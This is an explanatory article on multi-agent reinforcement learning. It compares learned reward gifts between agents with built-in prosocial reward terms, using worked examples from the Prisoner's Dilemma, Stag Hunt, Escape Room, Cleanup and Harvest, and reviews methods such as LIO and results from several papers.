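# Learned reward gifts and built-in concern for others in reinforcement-learning agents

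## Paying others and caring about others: the two approaches in one small game

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent learns from its own rewards, and an action that raises one agent's reward may lower the others' rewards by more. Researchers have tried two main ways of getting such agents to benefit one another. An agent can learn to give the others reward when they do what it needs, or a designer can include the others' outcomes in the agent's own reward, so that it scores higher when they do well. Researchers often describe the second approach as giving an agent concern for others, where "concern" refers to a term in the reward formula and doesn't imply feelings.

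### Learning from reward

A reward is a number that an agent receives after it acts, such as 1 for eating an apple or −1 for pulling a lever. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, usually a neural network that maps the agent's observations to a probability for each possible action. The usual aim, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards normally counting somewhat less than earlier ones. A common method is the policy gradient. The agent plays an episode, adds up the reward that followed each of its actions, and shifts its policy toward the actions followed by high reward. Over thousands of episodes, those actions become more and more likely.

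In a Markov game, several agents act in the same environment. The next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward function. Learning is harder than with a single agent because each agent has to learn about the others, whose behavior keeps changing as they learn too.

An agent's extrinsic reward is the reward it gets from the environment. An intrinsic reward is a term the agent computes internally and adds to the extrinsic reward, and the agent learns from the sum. The distinction matters when measuring performance, because the sum can be high even when the extrinsic reward is low.

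A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly (defecting), yet all do worse if they all defect than if they all cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, define it by three conditions. First, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating always raises the group's total reward. Second, switching lowers that agent's own reward. Third, every agent prefers cooperation by all to defection by all. The dilemma is strict if switching lowers the agent's own reward whatever the others do, and partial if it does so only for some of their choices.

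### Four games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest of the games that recur in this research. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell below is the row player's reward.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained agents on these payoffs in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, and Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) also use them in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. Altmann and colleagues use the usual terms for the two incentives to defect: greed, when the other player cooperates and defecting earns 0 instead of −1, and fear, when the other player defects and defecting earns −2 instead of −3. If both players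 defect, each gets −2, although each would have got −1 if both had cooperated.

Yang and colleagues designed Escape Room, a game in which somebody has to do a job that the game doesn't reward. The agents start in a room with a lever and a door. An agent earns 10 for leaving by the door, but the door opens only while enough of the others are at the lever. An agent loses 1 for going to the lever, and also for any other move while too few agents are there. The episode ends when somebody gets out, or after five steps. With two agents, one of them needed at the lever, the best possible total is 10 − 1 = 9. With three agents and two needed, it is 8. Agents that learned only from their own extrinsic reward fell far short of these totals, because they stayed where they were or went straight to the door and were penalized. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses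 a slightly different version in which agents lose reward only for pulling the lever, so selfish agents finish at 0 rather than below it.

The other two games take place on a grid, where agents collect apples worth 1 each. In Cleanup, which comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), waste builds up in a body of water away from the apple field. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and past a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts with the waste just above that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean. Cleaning earns nothing, while the agents who stay in the field collect the apples it makes possible.

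In Harvest, agents cooperate by limiting how many apples they take. Apples regrow faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch with no apples left never recovers. The agent that takes the last apple gets all the benefit of it, while the whole group shares the loss of the patch. Hughes and colleagues class Cleanup as a public goods dilemma, where individuals must give up some of their own reward to provide something for everyone, and Harvest as a commons dilemma, where individuals are tempted to use up something that belongs to everyone. Harvest is also called Commons or Commons Harvest.

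Scores from different papers are hard to compare directly because papers sometimes use the same name for different games. Yang and colleagues' version of Cleanup has two agents on a map of at most 10 by 10 squares, while Hughes and colleagues' version had five agents on a larger map. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest, agents can fire a beam that reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. In Altmann and colleagues' 12-agent version, a hit takes away no reward but freezes the target for 25 steps.

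Group size alone can determine whether selfish learning goes wrong. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Harvest, adding players one at a time. With two to four players, the agents kept the apples regrowing in all five training runs. With five to seven, performance collapsed because the agents quickly ate all the apples and none could regrow. Each additional player slightly reduced the harm that an overeating agent did to itself.

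### Whose reward, who sets it, and when

The remedies differ in whose reward they change, who sets the change, and whether it is set before the agents learn or while they are learning.

A reward gift is reward that one agent sends to another and that the recipient learns from. It changes the recipient's reward, and the giver's too if giving is penalized. In Yang and colleagues' work, the giver sets the amount with an incentive function, a learned function that maps the other agents' actions to a reward for each of them. During learning, this function changes at the same pace as the agents' policies.

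A fixed prosocial motive is the opposite on all three counts. It is a term for others' outcomes in the agent's own reward, the designer chooses it, and it stays the same from the first episode to the last. The simplest version adds a fraction of the others' rewards. Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues brought into these games, penalizes the agent for earning less than others, more than others, or both. Homeostatic coupling is also a fixed prosocial motive, because the designer makes one agent's reward depend on how far another agent's internal state, such as its energy level, is from its target.

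| Approach | Whose reward changes | Who sets the change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward gift | The recipient's, and the giver's if giving has a cost | The giving agent | During learning |
| Fixed prosocial motive | The agent's own | The designer | Before learning |
| Evolved motive | The agent's own | Selection among agents | During learning, but more slowly than the policy changes |
| Reward exchange | Every participant's | The participants, by agreement | Before play |

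The last two rows are in-between cases. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) describes agents whose intrinsic reward comes from a small network that evolves, so nobody writes the motive by hand and no single agent chooses it. In reward exchange, which Willis and colleagues proposed in a 2023 paper, all agents agree in advance to keep a certain share of their rewards and divide the rest among the others.

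That paper also contains an objection to built-in motives. A self-interested party may have no good reason to install one in its agent, since the motive makes the agent act on things other than the reward its owner wants. The objection is strong when rival companies field the agents, but much weaker when one designer controls them all. Reward gifts avoid it on the giver's side, because the giver makes them to increase its own extrinsic reward. However, they require a channel through which one agent's gift enters another agent's learning. In Yang and colleagues' system, the recipient cannot refuse a gift.

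### The Prisoner's Dilemma worked through

Suppose we build concern for others into an agent by setting its reward to its own payoff plus *w* times the other player's payoff. The agent is selfish at *w* = 0 and weighs both payoffs equally at *w* = 1.

If the other player cooperates:

- cooperating gives −1 + *w*(−1) = −1 − *w*
- defecting gives 0 + *w*(−3) = −3*w*

Cooperating is better when −1 − *w* > −3*w*, which means 2*w* > 1, or *w* > 1/2.

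If the other player defects:

- cooperating gives −3 + *w*(0) = −3
- defecting gives −2 + *w*(−2) = −2 − 2*w*

Cooperating is better when −3 > −2 − 2*w*, which again means *w* > 1/2.

So an agent with *w* above 1/2 always prefers to cooperate. The two thresholds agree because, with these payoffs, cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2 in either case. The threshold is the loss divided by the gain.

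Reward exchange gives an equivalent threshold. If both players keep a share *s* of their reward and hand over the rest, a player who cooperates loses *s* × 1 and gets back (1 − *s*) × 2, so cooperating raises the player's total reward when *s* is below 2/3. At that threshold, each player keeps two thirds of their own reward and receives one third of the other's, which is the same ratio as *w* = 1/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Willis and colleagues analyzed in 2023, cooperating takes 1 from the player and gives 3 to the other, so the players can keep up to three quarters. The figure of 1/2 is therefore specific to this payoff table.

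Such a threshold can't be read off a table for Harvest or Cleanup, but Willis and colleagues estimated it by experiment in their 2025 paper. They started with seven selfishly trained agents and gradually lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept, until the group's total reward was no longer statistically worse than the best they had measured. They reached this point at shares of about 0.29 in Harvest and 0.25 in Cleanup. Since each agent divides the rest equally among the six others, these shares correspond to weights of about 0.4 and 0.5 on each of the others' rewards, relative to its own (0.71 ÷ 6 ÷ 0.29, and 0.75 ÷ 6 ÷ 0.25). The estimates are rough, because they come from five training runs and a coarse set of shares, but they are not far from the small game's 1/2.

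Now suppose one player, the payer, gives the other, the recipient, a gift *x* from its own reward whenever the recipient cooperates. If the payer cooperates, the recipient gets −1 + *x* for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If the payer defects, the recipient gets −3 + *x* for cooperating and −2 for defecting. In both cases, the recipient does better by cooperating when *x* is above 1. Yang and colleagues derive the same condition in a more general form, in which the gift for cooperating must exceed any gift for defecting by more than 1.

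This arrangement gives the payer no reason to cooperate. When *x* = 1.5, the payoffs, including gifts, are as follows, with the payer's reward first.

| | Recipient cooperates | Recipient defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Payer cooperates** | −2.5, 0.5 | −3, 0 |
| **Payer defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other player does, the recipient does better by cooperating and the payer does better by defecting. They settle in the lower left cell, where the payer gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 and the recipient gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. Both do better than the −2 they would get without payment. With a gift of *x*, the payer ends with −*x* and the recipient with −3 + *x*, so both gain over mutual defection when *x* is between 1 and 2. A payer that considers only its own reward would push the gift down toward 1.

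When Yang and colleagues paired one agent that could give rewards with an ordinary learner, the pair did reach this outcome, with the giver defecting, the recipient cooperating, and their extrinsic rewards adding up to about −3. But the experiment does not test the upper limit of 2, because giving did not reduce the giver's own reward in those runs.

If both players give gifts, each has a reason to cooperate. The gift a player gives depends only on what the other player does, so it doesn't affect the giver's own choice, and the gift they receive makes cooperation worth more than defection whenever *x* is above 1. Both therefore cooperate, the gifts cancel, and each player ends up with −1. Yang and colleagues proved that two of their gift-giving agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game, and in training the joint reward came close to −2.

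Two agents with *w* above 1/2 also get −1 each. The approaches give different results when only one player pays gifts or has built-in concern. An agent is exploited if it ends up with less than it would have earned by refusing to cooperate. An agent with built-in concern keeps cooperating with a selfish partner and earns −3, when defecting would have earned it −2. The paid cooperator also gets an extrinsic reward of −3, so it is exploited by that measure, but if the gift is counted, it gets −1.5 and is not exploited as long as the payer keeps paying.

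The two approaches also respond differently to changes in the payoffs. If every payoff in the table doubles, the threshold for *w* stays at 1/2, because the cost and benefit of cooperating both double. The gift, however, must now exceed 2, so a payment of 1.5 is no longer enough. The threshold for *w* does change if the ratio of cost to benefit changes. For example, if the benefit fell from 2 to 1.5 while the cost stayed at 1, *w* would have to exceed 2/3.

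The third question is which approach works in large groups. An agent that gives rewards has only one gift to set when it has one partner, but with a dozen it has to work out whose behavior is worth rewarding and how much to give each of them. An agent with built-in concern needs some way of knowing how all twelve are doing.

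## Giving reward as an ordinary action

The simplest way to let an agent give reward to others is to add "give reward" to its list of actions, alongside moving and turning. Nobody tells the agent when or why to give. It tries the action at random early in training, and standard reinforcement learning then makes giving more or less common depending on the reward that follows. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced this design and compared three rules for where the value of a gift comes from.

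Under the zero-sum rule, a giver loses exactly the reward it gives, and it can give any number of times. Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent starts the episode with a budget that it can only give away. Giving doesn't reduce the agent's own reward, but once the budget runs out, it can't give again until the next episode. Under the replenishable-budget rule, the budget starts at zero and grows as the agent collects reward from the environment. Gifts from other agents don't add to the budget, since that could create a feedback loop.

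Zero-sum gifts leave the group's total reward unchanged. Budget gifts add to the total, so with a large enough budget, agents could learn to seek gifts instead of doing the task.

### The Harvest experiment

Lupu and Precup trained groups of ten agents on Harvest, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent had a tagging beam that took other agents out of the game for 25 steps, with no reward or penalty to either side. Each also had a gifting beam with the same range, which split a gift of 1 (the value of one apple) equally among the agents it reached. The fixed budget was 40, and the replenishable budget grew by 1 for every two apples collected. Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agents couldn't tell one another apart.

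The experiment had four measures:

- return: the average reward per agent, including gifts
- sustainability: the average time at which agents collected apples, which is low if they strip the field early
- peace: the average number of agents not tagged out
- equality: 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality

All the groups did about equally well for the first 1,000 episodes. Then the agents without gifting and those with either kind of budget began to strip the field, and their returns collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500. The zero-sum agents dipped only briefly and settled at their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. The slower groups recovered, and all the groups ended with the same levels of peace and equality, so zero-sum gifting helped the agents reach a sustainable harvest sooner but did not improve the harvest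 they eventually reached.

Tagging made the harvest sustainable in every group. The agents learned to tag enough of one another out of the game that the rest couldn't eat apples faster than they regrew. Gifts played no part by then, because agents had almost stopped giving under all three rules. The budget groups still used the gift action occasionally, but only to wait when their budget was empty.

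One of Lupu and Precup's two explanations for the head start is that zero-sum gifting taught agents to aim. Early in training, agents choose many actions at random, so they often give by accident. An accidental gift lowers a zero-sum agent's reward by 1 if another agent is in range and has no effect otherwise, which gives it a reason to tag whoever is in front of it. These agents could therefore already aim accurately when apples became scarce. For most of the time that the other groups were collapsing, the zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifting, yet kept more competitors out of the game.

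The other explanation is that gifts encouraged restraint. When Lupu and Precup switched off both beams and tested the agents without retraining them, zero-sum agents from episodes 1,500 to 3,000 harvested more sustainably than the rest and sometimes left isolated apples alone. Later in training, they became as greedy as the others. Budget gifts may not have had this effect because giving them brought neither reward nor penalty, so agents got little feedback about what the gifting beam did.

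The aiming explanation doesn't require any agent to learn that gifts influence others. Agents would have the same reason to tag if the action lowered their own reward by 1 whenever another agent was in range and gave that agent nothing. Lupu and Precup didn't train a group with such an action, so their results can't separate the effect of receiving gifts from the effect of losing reward by giving them.

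### Risky coordination games

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) studied zero-sum gifts in games where cooperation is stable once agents reach it. Its main example was Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt or forage, and hunting gives a high payoff only if both hunt. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other hunts | Other forages |
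|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | *r*, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, *r* | 1, 1 |

The number *r* is the payoff for hunting alone. Wang and colleagues used −2, −6 and −10 as low, medium and high risk.

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma has just one, mutual defection. Stag Hunt has two stable equilibria, one in which both players hunt and one in which both forage, and an unstable one in which they choose at random. If the other player hunts with probability *p*, hunting earns 2*p* + *r*(1 − *p*) on average and foraging earns 1. Hunting is better when *p* is above (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*), which is 3/4 at low risk, 7/8 at medium risk and 11/12 at high risk. Agents that start undecided therefore tend to end up foraging, although both would earn more if they both hunted.

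The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. To map the basins, Wang and colleagues modeled how two policy-gradient agents learn as a system of equations and followed it from many starting points. More of these points led to hunting when the agents could also give reward, and the share rose with the size of the gift.

Wang and colleagues say this happens because gifts reduce risk: an agent that has received a gift loses less by hunting alone. This explanation is inconsistent with their own equations. Both players choose their action and their gift at the same time, so the gift a player receives doesn't depend on its action. At medium risk, a gift of 10 raises the payoff for hunting alone from −6 to 4, but it also raises the payoff for foraging from 1 to 11. Foraging is still better by 7, so the gift cancels out of the recipient's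 update.

The larger basin must come from the reward an agent gives up when it makes a gift. In these equations, an update strengthens an action by its probability times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the agent's average. If both agents hunt 80% of the time at medium risk, hunting earns 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−6) = 0.4 and foraging earns 1, so without gifts both agents drift toward foraging.

Now suppose each agent also gives away 10 half the time, whether it hunts or forages. Leaving out the gifts it receives, its average payoff falls from 0.52 to −4.48. The two actions without a gift now both look good by comparison:

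- hunting without giving (40% of the time) is 4.88 above average, so its update is 0.4 × 4.88 = 1.95
- foraging without giving (10% of the time) is 5.48 above average, so its update is 0.1 × 5.48 = 0.55

As the agent learns to stop giving, it shifts mostly toward hunting, because it was already hunting more often. If we solve the equations in small steps from this starting point, the probability of hunting passes 7/8 before the agents stop giving, and both end up hunting.

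Wang and colleagues then trained deep Q-networks with a gift of 10, using 1,024 randomly initialized runs for each game. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with everybody hunting.

| Version of Stag Hunt | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Three players, medium risk | 7.8% | 12.1% |
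| Four players, medium risk | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten rounds, medium risk | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifting helped most where the risk was high, but about four in five runs there still failed to reach the better equilibrium. The benefit shrank as players were added. At low risk, agents did slightly worse with gifting than without it, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. These agents learn from stored experience rather than exact equations, so the gifts they receive could matter in ways the calculation above leaves out.

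Giving didn't last here either. When Wang and colleagues started a run with frequent gifts, the agents gave less and less as they learned to hunt. They also proved that nobody gives at any equilibrium of a one-shot game in which players don't randomize their actions, because an agent always earns more by taking the same action without the gift. Adding zero-sum gifts therefore doesn't change these equilibria. Gifts can help agents reach the better of two equilibria in Stag Hunt, but a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no better equilibrium to reach. The proof doesn't cover repeated games, where a player's next move can depend on whether it received a gift.

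### Why learning to give is hard

A gift works by changing what the recipient learns, which takes time. Yang and colleagues use the two-agent Escape Room to show why this is a problem. Suppose one agent sees the other pull the lever and can then transfer 2 units of its own reward to that agent. The gift raises the recipient's reward from −1 to +1, so repeated gifts would teach it to keep pulling the lever. But the door is already open in the current episode, so the giver ends with 8 if it gives and 10 if it doesn't.

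Standard reinforcement learning compares the rewards that follow an action within the same episode, so it counts the gift as a loss of 2. The recipient updates its policy afterward, and its behavior usually changes only after many updates over several episodes. By then, the giver's learning rule cannot credit the improvement to the earlier gifts. When Yang and colleagues gave ordinary learners a give-reward action, some of them solved Escape Room, but the results varied widely between runs.

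The delay matters less if the recipient can respond within the episode. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) describes a game in which players take turns giving away or discarding their own chips. Giving fell to zero as the agents learned, but reinforcement learning could sustain it when a bot that returned gifts replaced one of the players. Lupu and Precup similarly point out that in biology, helping others in the hope of a later return requires many opportunities to help and a way to recognize cheats. Harvest provides many opportunities, but its agents can't recognize one another. Making each agent's identity visible would fix that, but each agent would then have to learn a separate giving policy for every other agent.

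### Later comparisons

Later experiments have mostly used gifting as a baseline, and it has done poorly. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) trained groups of two, four and eight agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could give reward reached the same poor equilibrium as agents trained selfishly, as expected from Wang and colleagues' proof.

*MEDIATE* (2024) reports tests on the Coin Game, in which agents collect colored coins and taking a coin of another agent's color harms that agent. With six agents, 16% of the coins that gifting agents collected were their own color, the same as for ordinary learners and about the 1/6 expected if they ignored color. The best method reached 50%. With two agents and scaled-down rewards, the figures were 50% for ordinary learners and zero-sum gifting, 54% for budget gifting and 97% for the best method. In Harvest,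 the final scores for both kinds of gifting and ordinary learning were within the margin of error of one another. This doesn't contradict Lupu and Precup, whose zero-sum agents gained in speed, which final scores don't measure.

Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*. Their agents used small simulated quantum circuits in place of neural networks and played repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down. Kölle and colleagues trained each method 15 times, with a gift value of 1 and a budget of 10 per episode.

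Zero-sum agents soon stopped giving, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled into mutual defection, just like agents that couldn't give. Budget gifting did a little better. It produced short spells of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, partial success in Stag Hunt and a late improvement in Chicken, along with periods in which one agent exploited the other. In Harvest, by contrast, zero-sum gifting did better than budget gifting. These games have no tagging beam to master, so the loss of reward from each zero-sum gift may have just discouraged giving.

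The method that performed best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, reaching mutual cooperation more than 87% of the time, also passes rewards between agents. An agent whose situation is improving sends the other a fixed reward, and the other replies with a reward or a penalty depending on how it is doing itself. The agents follow this protocol by design instead of learning that giving is worthwhile.

This one study is limited evidence. Quantum circuits are an unusual kind of learner, and Kölle and colleagues' circuits did worse than an ordinary neural network in Harvest, where the researchers didn't test gifting. The size of the gift may also have been wrong, since Altmann and colleagues point out that researchers have used a value of 1 in several of these methods without examining it. But the results agree with the earlier ones. Gifting as an ordinary action can speed up learning or help agents reach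 a better equilibrium in some games, but it hasn't proved to be a general way of producing cooperation, and agents rarely keep giving.

### Payments fixed in advance

Payments work much better when the payer commits to them before anybody acts. Christoffersen and colleagues let one agent propose a contract that moves reward between agents according to what they do, and the contract takes effect only if all of them accept. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, one such contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5. A lone defector then gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, which is less than the −1 it would get by cooperating. A lone cooperator gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5, which is more than the −2 for mutual defection. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and both have reason to sign, since they will get −1 each instead of −2. In training, agents with such contracts reached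 the best possible total in the Prisoner's Dilemma with two, four and eight players.

A single payer can also benefit from committing. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) analyze people who each choose a payment rule for their learning agent and keep it fixed while the agents learn. As in the previous section's single-payer game, their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma ends with the payer's agent defecting, the recipient's agent cooperating, and both better off than without payment. One of the players can raise its reward from 1/3 to nearly 5/3 this way. The delay in the recipient's learning does no harm here because the payment stays in place until the recipient has learned. Kolumbus and colleagues leave open how people would arrive at such a rule.

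In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026), the payer calculates the amount. A player promises a payment that the recipient gets only if it follows an agreed strategy. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, any payment between 0.2 and 0.8 suits both sides, just as any gift between 1 and 2 did in the previous section. The paper proves that, in games made up of separate two-player interactions, such payments can support the outcome with the highest total reward. However, a player might still gain by changing its payments and actions together, and ruling this out requires a mediator who makes the whole arrangement binding. The paper also gives a learning procedure in which each player recalculates its payments at every step and uses gradient learning only to choose its actions, so players don't have to discover by trial and error that paying is worthwhile.

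## Learning what to pay by predicting how the recipient will learn

An agent that gives reward as an ordinary action can't link a gift to its result, because the recipient's behavior changes only in later episodes. Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), calculates how a gift changes the recipient's next learning update and how that update changes the giver's own extrinsic reward. The giver then adjusts its gifts to increase that reward.

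### The calculation

A LIO agent has two parts that learn separately. The policy chooses ordinary actions, such as moving or cleaning. The incentive function takes in the agent's observations and the other agents' latest actions, and outputs how much reward to give each of them. Every agent can both give and receive rewards, but the calculation is easier to follow with one giver and one recipient.

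At every step, the recipient learns from its total reward:

*R* = *r* + *g*

Here *r* is the recipient's extrinsic reward and *g* is the gift. The size of the gift depends on *η*, the adjustable weights of the giver's incentive function. If there are several givers, the recipient adds up their gifts.

After an episode, the recipient uses a policy gradient to change the weights of its policy from *θ* to *θ*′:

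*θ*′ = *θ* + *β* Σₜ *G*ₜ ∇log *π*(*a*ₜ)

The sum runs over the steps of the episode. The term ∇log *π*(*a*ₜ) is the direction to shift the weights to make the action at step *t* more likely. *G*ₜ is the discounted total reward from that step on, and *β* is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Because *G*ₜ includes gifts, the new weights *θ*′ depend on *η*.

The giver adjusts *η* to increase

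*J* = *E* − *αL*

where *E* is the extrinsic reward it expects in the next episode, when the recipient acts on its new weights. *L* is the discounted sum of the gifts it gave in the episode before, and *α* sets how heavily they count against it. Gifts that the giver itself receives don't appear in *J*.

Since *η* affects *E* only through the recipient's update, the chain rule gives

∂*E*/∂*η* = (∂*θ*′/∂*η*) × (∂*E*/∂*θ*′)

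The first factor is how much a slightly larger gift would have changed what the recipient learned, which the giver computes by differentiating the update formula above. The second is how much a change in the recipient's policy would change the giver's extrinsic reward. To estimate this, the giver applies the policy gradient to the recipient's actions but scores them by its own extrinsic reward. With several recipients, the giver multiplies the two factors for each one and adds up the results.

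One cycle of training goes as follows:

1. The agents play an episode with their current *θ* and *η*, giving and receiving gifts.
2. Each recipient updates its policy to *θ*′.
3. The agents play a second episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver uses the second episode to update its *η*, and the cycle starts again.

The second episode measures the effect of the gifts in the first. In a two-agent test, Yang and colleagues also tried a version that used one episode both to give the gifts and to measure their effect. Its results varied more, and the giver earned less and gave away more reward than it needed to.

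The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the calculation at work. Let *p* be the recipient's probability of cooperating, *c* the gift for cooperating and *d* the gift for defecting. Cooperating costs the recipient 1 whatever the giver does, so in a single round its update is

*p*′ = *p* + *β*(*c* − *d* − 1)

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.1. Without gifts, *p* falls to 0.4. With a gift of 1.5 for cooperating and nothing for defecting, *p* rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. The giver earns 2 more when the recipient cooperates (−1 instead of −3 if the giver cooperates, 0 instead of −2 if it defects). Raising *c* by 1 therefore raises *p*′ by 0.1 and the giver's expected extrinsic reward by 0.2. Raising *d* by 1 lowers both by the same amounts.

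These slopes are the same at every gift size, so each update increases *c* and reduces *d*. Their difference eventually passes 1, and from then on the recipient cooperates more and more. If both players are LIO agents, each has this effect on the other, which is how Yang and colleagues proved that they converge to mutual cooperation. The proof includes no cost of giving and no upper limit on gifts, so the gift can grow far above the minimum of 1.

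### What the giver has to know

A giver needs the recipient's policy weights and learning rule to compute the first factor. In the main experiments, LIO agents had direct access to both. Yang and colleagues also tested a decentralized version, in which the giver finds the weights that best explain the recipient's past actions and then simulates its update. The giver still needs to know the recipient's observations and rewards, and that it learns by reinforcement. Rival companies might be unwilling to share that information about their agents.

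The giver must also see what the recipient does before it decides on a gift. In Escape Room, all agents commit to their actions and reveal them before any agent gives a reward. In Cleanup, the incentive function receives a list of which agents fired their cleaning beams.

Gifts range from zero to a cap, so LIO agents can reward but not punish. Yang and colleagues set the cap at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games, which was enough to outweigh the reward an agent gives up by cooperating. Whoever sets the cap needs a rough idea of how large that lost reward is, and Altmann and colleagues found that LIO often cooperates less when the scale of the rewards changes.

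The method also relies on the recipient to learn from every gift. The recipient cannot refuse a gift, although Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some. The recipient has to keep trying different actions, since an agent that never pulls the lever cannot learn from a gift for pulling it. In their experiments, the researchers therefore made all agents act at random some of the time.

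### Where the cost falls

Under the zero-sum rule of the previous section, a gift of 1.5 subtracts 1.5 from the reward that the giver's policy learns from. In LIO, the gift adds 1.5 to the reward that the recipient's policy learns from but subtracts nothing from the giver's. It counts against the giver only in *J*, the objective that trains the incentive function. A LIO gift therefore adds to the total reward that the group learns from, rather than transferring reward from one agent to another.

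Yang and colleagues defend this design by arguing that the policy doesn't decide on gifts, so penalizing it for them would discourage whatever ordinary actions it happened to be taking at the time. In their give-reward baselines, the policy did decide on gifts, so it was penalized for them. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that gifts from outside the giver's own reward partly change the game that the agents were supposed to solve. Measuring success in extrinsic reward keeps the gifts from inflating LIO's scores, but it doesn't show that the givers could have covered the gifts from their own reward.

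Yang and colleagues report that the cost term, weighted by *α*, starts pushing gifts toward zero before either side has had time to learn what the gifts do. Giving dies out if *α* is too large, but agents may give for no purpose if it is zero.

Adding the cost to the one-round example shows why. The recipient cooperates with probability *p*, so raising *c* by 1 adds *αp* to the giver's cost and 2*β* to its expected reward. The giver raises the gift only if 2*β* is greater than *αp*. In their Prisoner's Dilemma runs, Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of *β* = 0.001. At *p* = 0.5, *α* would have to be below 2 × 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.004. A giver that bore the full cost of its gifts (*α* = 1) would stop giving, although each act of cooperation is worth 2 to it.

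The full cost looks too high because *J* counts the benefit for only one episode, while the change in the recipient's policy can last much longer. If the change persisted, the extra gift would return 0.002 per episode and recover its cost of 0.5 after 250 episodes. Yang and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest differentiating through a whole sequence of the recipient's updates.

In practice, they gave the cost little weight. They set *α* to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup. In Escape Room they set it to 1, but they used a separate optimizer for the cost, with a learning rate a tenth of that for the rest of *J*. This optimizer rescales its steps, so an *α* of 1 doesn't give the cost its full weight.

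### The original experiments

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of LIO agents played 60,000 episodes of five rounds each and could see both players' previous moves. Over 20 runs, they learned to cooperate, consistent with the proof. An earlier method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), did about as well. A LOLA agent also predicts the other agent's next update, but influences it through ordinary actions instead of gifts. Gifts therefore aren't the only way to reach cooperation in this game.

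A LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner ended up defecting while the other cooperated, as in the opening example, with a joint extrinsic reward near −3. Gifts were capped at 3, but paying stops being worthwhile at 2. A payer that had to fund a gift of 3 itself would have ended with −3, worse than the −2 it would get if both defected.

In Escape Room, LIO groups came close to the best possible totals of 9 with two agents and 8 with three, over 20 runs. The agents that ended up at the lever had received gifts for pulling it. Those that ended up leaving by the door received almost nothing by the end of training, since rewarding them brought the others no benefit. The decentralized version of LIO solved both games more slowly. LIO also reached the best possible total of 2 × 10 − 3 = 17 with five agents when three were needed at the lever.

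Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of ordinary learners with a give-reward action. One could give a fixed amount, set at 1.1, 1.5 or 2, and the other could choose any amount up to 2. These learners' results varied greatly between runs, and LOLA agents with a give-reward action were also unreliable.

A one-sided version of Escape Room shows the payer's role more clearly. The payer can leave only if the recipient pulls the lever, and it loses reward at every step until then. The recipient loses reward whenever it moves and can never earn any from the environment. With LIO as the payer and an ordinary learner as the recipient, total reward quickly reached about 9, whereas LOLA succeeded in two of 20 runs. Yang and colleagues also tried a payer that kept its policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes and learned only from the result at the end. This payer also improved, but far more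 slowly.

The recipient would have earned 0 by staying where it was, but its average reward stayed below 0 even with gifts included. Yang and colleagues explain that early gifts had taught it to pull the lever. By the time the gifts no longer covered the penalty, it was exploring too little to go back to staying put. Once the recipient has learned to pull the lever, LIO only needs to give enough to keep that policy in place, even if the gifts don't cover the penalty.

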